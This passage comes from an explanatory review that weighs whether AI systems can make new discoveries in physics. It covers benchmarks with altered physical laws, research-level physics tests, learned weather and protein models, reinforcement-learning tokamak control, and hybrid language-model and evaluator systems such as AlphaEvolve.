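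Zahavy's case depends on how little data Einstein had. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, but little else pointed to a new theory of gravity. Einstein therefore had almost no data from which to reach his theory by induction. He also could not deduce his starting assumptions, since they were the premises of the theory. He arrived at the main assumption, the equivalence principle, by imagining what a person would feel in a falling or accelerating lift. Zahavy concludes that artificial scientists need world models in which to run such imagined experiments.

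The same history is a problem for Silver and Sutton's view. Einstein finished general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory of gravity, before its best-known test, the solar eclipse observations of 1919. A system that could learn only from the results of its own experiments might have had no reason to abandon Newton's theory in 1911. Quantum theory fits their view better, because precise measurements of the light from hot objects forced Max Planck to look for a new formula.

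Replies to Zahavy have mostly disputed the word "structurally". *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) reviews several. Zheng-Xin argues that Einstein's route to general relativity was not the only possible one. Physicists did later derive the same equations without Einstein's lift thought experiment, starting from assumptions about a massless particle that carries gravity. However, they relied on quantum theory that did not exist in 1915, and they already knew the result they were trying to derive. Farmer accepts that most scientific abduction may need a body, but makes an exception for discoveries that two separately developed theories have the same structure. A system could plausibly recognise a shared structure from text and equations alone.

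*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tries to test the dispute experimentally. It splits the jump into four steps and tests the first two: abandoning a usual answer that breaks the stated constraints, and finding a correct one. Several models did both, but the researchers gave them the constraints, whereas Einstein had to work out himself which constraints mattered.

Success outside physics has weakened Zahavy's claim further. Google's Co-Scientist, a system built on language models, has proposed hypotheses whose predictions laboratories later confirmed, and *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) cites it as a reason to consider the limit unsettled. Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of the orbit experiment, told *Nature* that the AI disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture was a real conceptual advance because it introduced small new abstractions. He added that it still combined ideas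 from the mathematical literature. Much good human research could be described the same way, so it is hard to name a result that would prove a jump had taken place.

Hla's experiment does not settle the matter either. He gave his model Einstein's lift thought experiment, which supplied the idea that Zahavy considers hardest to reach, but the model still made no progress. It was evidently too weak to deduce the consequences. Testing a stronger date-limited model with and without the hint would separate the ability to reach the idea from the ability to reason from it.

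### Laws that contradict the textbooks

Researchers can avoid the shortage of old text by testing models on invented laws of physics. NewtonBench, which Tianshi Zheng and colleagues released in 2025, gives a language model a simulated world in which a physical law has been changed. Gravity might weaken with a different power of distance. The model chooses experiments, sees the results and has to state the law. The benchmark has 324 tasks across 12 areas of physics, which vary in the difficulty of the equation and the complexity of the system (*Model Discovery Agent*, 2026).

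This tests the inherited-error claim well, because the real law appears many times in the model's training data and the model has to reject it based on a few measurements. Zheng and colleagues found that leading models could do this in simple settings. Their success rate fell sharply as the systems became more complicated, and even a little noise in the measurements lowered it. Some of the stronger models did worse with a code interpreter, because they stopped exploring too early and settled for a formula that fitted well enough. These results are for models from 2025 and probably understate what current models can do.

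A complicated wrong formula can predict well, just as ellipses did in the orbit experiments, so researchers often score both prediction and whether the formula is the true law. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), a later study that uses NewtonBench, checks whether the proposed formula is mathematically equivalent to the true one, ignoring the values of constants, and then measures its prediction errors on 5,000 new inputs.

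Newer benchmarks use real scientific problems and find the same gap. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) combines published problems with altered versions, such as an earthquake law with an extra term for how the ground absorbs shaking. Models had trouble finding formulas that both fitted the data and made scientific sense. They also did not reliably choose the best of their own candidates, so some failures came after a model had already proposed a good formula. In *EurekaBench* (2026), the best of seven AI agents came close to human scientists in predictive accuracy, but the mechanisms the agents proposed gave much less insight into the phenomenon. Insight is harder to score than accuracy, so it is less certain how much less insight the agents gave than that they gave less.

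People could reduce the gap by changing what they reward. Mullainathan suggests judging a theory by its simplicity and how much it explains, as well as by its predictions. He also thinks a model needs to combine existing human knowledge with data from the real world and skill with mathematical objects, which would add to human data without replacing it.

### Research-level problems

Most physicists spend far more time doing calculations than looking for new laws. *PRBench* (2026), from Peking University, tests whether AI agents can reproduce the computational results of published papers. More than 20 research groups contributed 30 tasks from 11 subfields, including plasma physics and quantum optics, and experts first reproduced each result. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, earned 34% of the available credit but did not reproduce any paper's numerical results within the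 permitted error.

The agent failed to carry out a long calculation without a serious mistake. Limits on human knowledge don't explain this failure, because the agent had a paper that explained the method. OpenAI has released several stronger models since that test in early 2026, so the score is more useful as a baseline than as a measure of what agents can do now.

The scores on another benchmark, CritPt, are in doubt. It consists of unpublished research-style problems written by working physicists. When it appeared in September 2025, the best models solved around 5% of the problems without tools, and *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) described a "striking gap" between this performance and what research requires. A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3% at its highest setting.

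Even that figure is probably too low. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), specialists solved 56 of the 70 problems themselves and found errors in 21. They repaired 19 of these and dropped two. They identified only five mistakes by the model. If it made no others, it would score about 91% on the remaining 54 problems. The official system reports only a total score, so outsiders can't tell how many correct answers it rejected. Anthropic has separately collected expert corrections to 31 of the problem statements. A low CritPt score is therefore poor evidence that language models can't do research-level physics, and a high one, like a high FrontierMath score, would not show that they can find anything new.

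### New results in theoretical physics

Language models have also contributed to new results in physics. The best-known example, *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use quantities called amplitudes to calculate how gluons scatter. An amplitude depends on each gluon's helicity, roughly the direction of its spin relative to its motion. A standard argument implies that the simplest contribution to the amplitude, called the tree amplitude, is zero when one gluon has negative helicity and all the others have positive helicity. The paper shows that this argument fails for a special arrangement of momenta and gives a formula for the amplitude in that case.

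According to OpenAI's February 2026 announcement, the human authors worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons and got very complicated expressions. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then took about 12 hours to produce a proof, which the physicists checked against several known requirements. People also chose the problem and found the loophole. OpenAI had an interest in making its models look good, and its staff were among the authors.

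The result has held up so far. A month later, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extended it to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. In August, *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS$_4$* (2026) derived the formula for four gluons by a different method.

But no particle collider can measure this amplitude, because the special arrangement requires complex momenta or a spacetime with two dimensions of time. The result was instead checked mathematically, as the proofs about the zeta function were. It shows that a model trained on human text can help correct a standard belief among physicists, which counts against the strictest ceiling claim. The model did so by finding a consequence of an accepted theory, not by replacing the theory.

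Such contributions are becoming cheap. The physics blog 4gravitons discusses a case in which a significant next step in an existing research programme cost roughly $1,000. At least 90% of the computing cost went to the language model and the rest to the calculation. The blog's author was not very surprised, because current systems can follow this kind of recipe consistently. He also thinks the case provides little evidence about whether AI can make a breakthrough that defines a field. An established programme already has a question, methods and a way to recognise progress, much of which Einstein lacked in 1911.

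## Models trained on measurements and simulations of physical systems

In many physics problems, the equations are known but hard to solve quickly and accurately. Weather forecasters face this difficulty with moving air, and fusion engineers face it with hot magnetised gas. Critics of language models have a strong case for a better route here, because a network can learn from measurements or simulations of a physical system without reading anything about it.

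### Weather forecasts from past weather

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs two forecasting systems side by side. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) uses physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move. The newer AIFS is a neural network, and one version of it, AIFS ENS, has produced ensembles since July 2025. An ensemble is a set of slightly different forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the prediction is.

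The network takes in the current state of the atmosphere on a grid with points about 31 km apart and predicts the state six hours later. It then uses its own prediction as the next input, and continues in this way for 15 days. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, explain that the first version has 229 million parameters and learned by minimising a form of the continuous ranked probability score:

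$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}\,|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|X - X'|$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble and $y$ is the actual outcome. Suppose the temperature turned out to be 13°C. If every forecast had said 11°C, the score would be 2. If half had said 11°C and half 15°C, the average error would still be 2, but two randomly drawn forecasts would differ by 2 on average, so the score would be 1. Lower scores are better, so training favours forecasts that spread out when the outcome is uncertain.

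The network usually beats the physics model. In the medium range, up to 15 days ahead, its errors are typically 5% to 15% lower, according to Haiden and Chevallier in *Forecast performance 2025*. Its rain forecasts are about as accurate as the physics model's when looking half a day to a day further ahead. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) reports that another learned model, a version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on more than 96% of the targets tested for 2023.

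The physics model is still better at some things. AIFS predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately, but tends to underestimate their strength. When Storm Hans dropped up to 446 mm of rain on parts of the southern Alps in a day, both ensembles underestimated the peak, and AIFS ENS seemed to underestimate it more. One likely reason is that its grid is coarser than the physics model's, which has points about 9 km apart. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the physics model indispensable for fine detail.

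### Training data that a physics model helped to make

AIFS learned from no human text, but its training data combined observations with physics-based forecasts. ECMWF trained the second version, released in May 2026, on a reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2022, then fine-tuned it on more recent analyses. An analysis is an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment, which ECMWF makes by correcting a short physics-based forecast with observations. AIFS also starts each forecast from the physics model's estimate of current conditions. The first version of AIFS ENS made worse forecasts when ECMWF tested it with estimates from a new version of the physics model, so ECMWF had to upgrade both systems on the same day.

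A network can forecast better than the physics model that helped make its training data because it is trained to predict the next analysis, which observations have already corrected, rather than the physics model's forecast. It can therefore learn errors in the analyses, especially where observations are sparse, without copying the physics model's forecasting errors. The analyses also affect the scoring. At short lead times, AIFS ENS can look worse than the physics ensemble when ECMWF checks both against its own analyses, but not when it checks them against observations from weather stations and balloons.

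Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues point out in *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) that researchers still disagree about whether such networks have learned how the atmosphere works or only the regularities in their training record. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested this in 2025 by removing every strong tropical cyclone from the training data of one network, FourCastNet. The network then failed to forecast the strongest cyclones. It did better when the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, so it could apply what it had learned in one place to another. It still needed strong cyclones from somewhere in its training data, which is a form of the ceiling claim applied to measurements.

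### Protein structures

AlphaFold 2, which John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It also uses similar sequences from other species, which help because amino acids that touch each other tend to change together during evolution. It outputs a position for each atom and an estimate of how reliable each part of the predicted structure is.

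The main part of the training loss compares predicted positions with measured ones:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\min\!\big(10\ \text{Å},\ \lVert x_{ij} - x_{ij}^{\text{measured}}\rVert\big)$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the position of atom $j$ in coordinates fixed to amino acid $i$, $N$ is the number of such pairs, and an ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre. The 10 Å cap, which training usually applies, keeps a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the loss.

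In 2020, AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median backbone error was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å), while the next best method's was 2.8 Å. No language model trained on biology papers could have matched this, because the papers do not describe the position of every atom in words.

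AlphaFold depended on decades of human work, though in experiments rather than writing. It learned from roughly 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental results. The archive's managers have estimated that an average structure would cost about $100,000 to determine again. At that rate, replacing all 170,000 would cost about $17 billion. DeepMind also used an early version of the network to predict the structures of about 350,000 more protein sequences and added the most reliable predictions to the training data.

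Accurate predictions again don't show how much physics the network has learned. In 2025, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested AlphaFold 3 and several similar systems. AlphaFold 3 is a later version that also predicts how small molecules attach to proteins. They altered an enzyme on the computer, removing most of the chemical groups that hold a molecule called ATP in place. The systems still often put ATP in the same pocket, presumably because their training data included many similar proteins with ATP there. Like the transformer trained on planetary orbits, they predicted familiar cases well without reliably representing the forces involved.

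### Plasma control learned in a simulator

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, a gas hot enough for nuclear fusion. Tall, narrow plasmas perform better, but they tend to drift up or down, and the drift grows exponentially unless a controller corrects it. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a network to command all of a tokamak's control coils. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) lists five tokamaks, including the original one, on which researchers have since demonstrated this kind of magnetic control.

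A recent example has an unusually simple reward. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, trained a controller for a machine in China that belongs to the energy company ENN. Of 251 discharges in one period, 95 ended in a disruption, and vertical drift caused 77% of those. At each step, the controller observes the plasma's height $Z_t$ relative to the middle of the machine and chooses a voltage between −180 and 180 volts for one set of coils. Its reward is

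$$r_t = |Z_{t-1}| - |Z_t|$$

so it earns reward by moving the plasma towards the middle and loses it by letting the plasma drift away. An attempt ends early if the plasma gets 5 cm from the middle.

The researchers trained the controller for 100,000 steps in a simulator that combines known equations for plasma and electrical circuits with measurements from real discharges. Before training, they checked the simulator with the machine's existing controller. In one discharge, the simulated plasma made large swings or escaped, although the real plasma had only oscillated. They fixed this by rescaling the simulated position signal and adding noise. After training, they compared controllers on a simulated discharge not used in training.

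| Controller | Time to settle | Late-weighted tracking error | Typical voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing (PID) | 77 ms | 6.67 | 35.7 V |
| Learned | 10 ms | 14.14 | 24.4 V |
| Learned, with a correction for lasting errors | 19 ms | 3.06 | 30.3 V |

The learned controller settled quickly and used less voltage, but it tracked its target less accurately until the researchers added a term that grows while an error persists. Adding the same kind of term to a second conventional controller cut its error by a factor of about ten. The term therefore compensated for differences between the model and the plasma whether or not the controller had learned by trial and error.

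On the real machine, the learned controller controlled the plasma for part of more than ten discharges and kept it stable each time. In seven representative cases, its average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, about the same as the existing controller's, and it used less control effort. This success is modest because the existing controller already holds some plasma shapes to within millimetres. The existing controller's main weakness is with other shapes, which often swing by about 5 cm, and these results do not establish that the learned controller would handle those better.

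The gap between simulator and machine is more obvious with harder targets. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) describes a system that controls how fast different parts of a plasma rotate. The controller followed its targets closely in simulation, where the measurements were smoother and the equipment responded without delay. In the real tokamak, it moved the plasma's rotation towards the targets, but some error remained.

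Simulators also provide information that real machines cannot. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), the controller, which has to run on the real machine, receives only noisy readings from magnetic sensors. A second network, needed only during training to evaluate the controller's actions, also receives the exact shape of the simulated plasma.

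### The cost of real experiments

The EXL-50U controller illustrates the particle physicist Kyle Cranmer's point that real experiments take time and money. Its practice attempts lasted at most 500 steps, so 100,000 steps took at least 200 attempts. On the real machine, that would have used nearly as many discharges as the 251 in the period the researchers analysed, and an untrained controller would have lost control of the plasma in many of them.

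Tess Smidt, a physicist at MIT, describes the same problem for gravitational-wave detectors in *Physics Is Different* (2026). She writes that experimental time is too valuable to risk on untested methods, so researchers usually prove them offline first. One detection system, Aframe, learned from millions of simulated gravitational waves mixed with real detector noise. It now identifies signals within seconds, about as reliably as traditional searches and with less computation.

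A system trained in a simulator still needs real measurements, because nothing in the simulator can reveal that its equations are wrong.

### Equations from data

Symbolic regression, the formula search used in the orbit experiments, at least produces a formula that a physicist can read. The search has to favour short formulas because a long enough one can fit any data, including measurement errors.

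Suppose someone drops a stone and measures that it has fallen 5.0, 19.5, 44.2 and 78.3 metres after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds. A simple way to choose a formula for these measurements is to score each candidate by its mean squared error plus 0.1 for every number, variable and operation it contains, and pick the one with the lowest score.

| Formula | Mean squared error | Symbols | Score | Prediction at 10 seconds |
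|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24.46\,t - 24.4$ | 24.0 | 5 | 24.5 | 220 m |
| $4.9\,t^2$ | 0.01 | 5 | 0.51 | 490 m |
| $-0.133\,t^3 + 5.9\,t^2 - 2.27\,t + 1.5$ | 0 | 19 | 1.9 | about 436 m |

The longest formula fits all four measurements exactly (apart from rounding), but it would be wrong by more than 50 metres at 10 seconds, ignoring air resistance. The score correctly selects $4.9\,t^2$, but this depends on the penalty of 0.1 per symbol, which a person chose. With a penalty below about 0.0007, the score would select the longest formula.

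Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), apply the same principle to whole programs. Their system, AlexNot, contains no neural network. It searches for programs that compress a dataset well, using an evolutionary search, with hints from hand-written routines that look for basic patterns. A version called AlexNot-ODE finds differential equations, which describe how fast something changes. For a cup of coffee at temperature $T$ in a room at $T_{\text{room}}$, the equation might be

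$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -k\,(T - T_{\text{room}})$$

The input is a list of times and temperatures, and the output is the formula on the right. This is harder than fitting a curve, because noise affects rates of change more than it affects the values themselves. If each thermometer reading can be wrong by 0.1°C, the rate calculated from two readings a second apart can be wrong by 0.2°C per second, far more than coffee cools in that time.

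Case and Danger report that AlexNot-ODE rediscovered equations from physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy data. These equations were already known, so rediscovering them is evidence that the search works, but not yet that it can find unknown laws. On ARC-AGI-2, the second version of François Chollet's puzzles, AlexNot solved 13.33% of a public set for $0.000035 per puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model from February 2026, solved about 77% of a different set at a far higher cost. AlexNot is therefore evidence that another method can be cheaper, but not yet that it can be as capable. Case and Danger do not want the field to abandon neural networks, and they got better results by combining AlexNot with one.

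### Strong at one task

In their own fields, these systems have a clear advantage over a language model working alone. A single 15-day forecast from AIFS ENS covers about half a million grid points, more than 100 quantities and 60 time steps, or over three billion numbers. Generating that many numbers as text would take an impractical amount of computation, even if a language model could get them right.

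But AIFS can't predict a protein's structure, and AlphaFold can't control a plasma. Smidt describes machine learning for gravitational waves as "bespoke", because researchers had to design the inputs, network, loss and training procedure for each task. Some models can transfer to related tasks. Microsoft's Aurora first learned to predict weather and climate data, then learned to forecast air pollution and ocean waves with further training. This breadth is useful, but it is limited to the Earth's atmosphere and oceans.

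People also did much of the intellectual work in advance. They decided that a protein's atomic positions were worth predicting, made the reward depend on the plasma's height, and set the penalty for long formulas. A general intelligence would have to make such choices itself. On current evidence, training on physical data is often a better way to build a particular scientific tool, but not a general intelligence.

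According to Harris, Cranmer doubts that AI will easily find a replacement for the theories of particle physics, some of which already make predictions accurate to many decimal places. He suggested modelling the motion of the atmosphere instead, because its large-scale behaviour has no simple description from first principles. The success of AIFS fits that advice.

### Language models that propose and simulators that score

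Developers can combine the two kinds of system. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model suggests changes to a computer program, and another program tests the result. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe the procedure.

1. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that gives any candidate program a numerical score.
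2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to the language model.
3. The language model writes modified versions.
4. The evaluator runs and scores them, and the best correct ones join the collection.

The loop then returns to step 2. It builds up a collection of better programs without changing the language model's parameters. Human text gives the model broad knowledge of programming and science, while the evaluator rejects ideas that sound good but fail. For a physical problem, the evaluator can be a simulator.

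Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system suggested quantum circuits for simulating molecules with a tenth of the error of earlier optimised circuits. It also improved a neural network that plans the flow of electricity through a grid, raising the share of cases in which the network found a workable plan from 14% to over 88%. These are the company's own figures. In the grid example, a language model helped to build a better specialised network, which weakens the idea that the two are rival routes to general intelligence.

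This approach depends on being able to score candidate algorithms quickly. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) notes that algorithms are often quick to evaluate, unlike laboratory experiments. It adds that AlphaEvolve can generate only a limited range of ideas without outside information, which is a reason to let such systems read the literature.

A robotic laboratory can replace the evaluator. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to one. The task was to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells, in a mixture of protein-building cellular machinery, salts, sugars and other ingredients. GPT-5 designed batches of mixtures, software rejected designs that the robots could not carry out, and the laboratory measured how much protein each mixture produced. GPT-5 then used the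 results to design the next batch.

Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, and the cost of making the protein fell to 40% below the best earlier result. GPT-5 set the new record within three rounds of getting access to relevant papers, so human text may have helped. The companies tested only one protein, and people still handled the reagents and improved the procedures. The 40% reduction also doesn't show how much the language model contributed, because it is measured against earlier published work, not against ordinary optimisation software given the same number of tests.

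### Each approach alone and the two together

The fairest test would give the same physical problem to a language model, a specialised system and a combination of the two. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues came close to this test in their work on equation discovery. In their combined system, LLM-SR, a language model writes the form of an equation as a short program, ordinary software fits the constants to the data, and the best attempts go back to the language model before it writes more. In 2024, LLM-SR beat several conventional symbolic regression programs on problems that included an oscillating system and the stretching of aluminium, especially on data outside the training range.

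The following year, they compared the combined system with a language model alone. One part of their benchmark contains 111 known physics equations rearranged into unfamiliar forms, to make recall from memory less useful. GPT-4o-mini found 8 of them alone and 35, still less than a third, as part of LLM-SR. The model working alone had a serious handicap, because it was given a description of the problem but not the data. The two studies used different problems, so they do not form a single three-way comparison, and the language models were weak by the standards of late 2026.

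*From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports an early result for plasma control. A team of language-model agents wrote controllers for a tokamak, tested them in a simulator and built on the designs that worked. The system beat the baseline at keeping the plasma going, but not at controlling it precisely over the full run. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes the system. The controllers were scored in a simulator, so they have not yet been tested with the delays and noisy sensors of a real machine.
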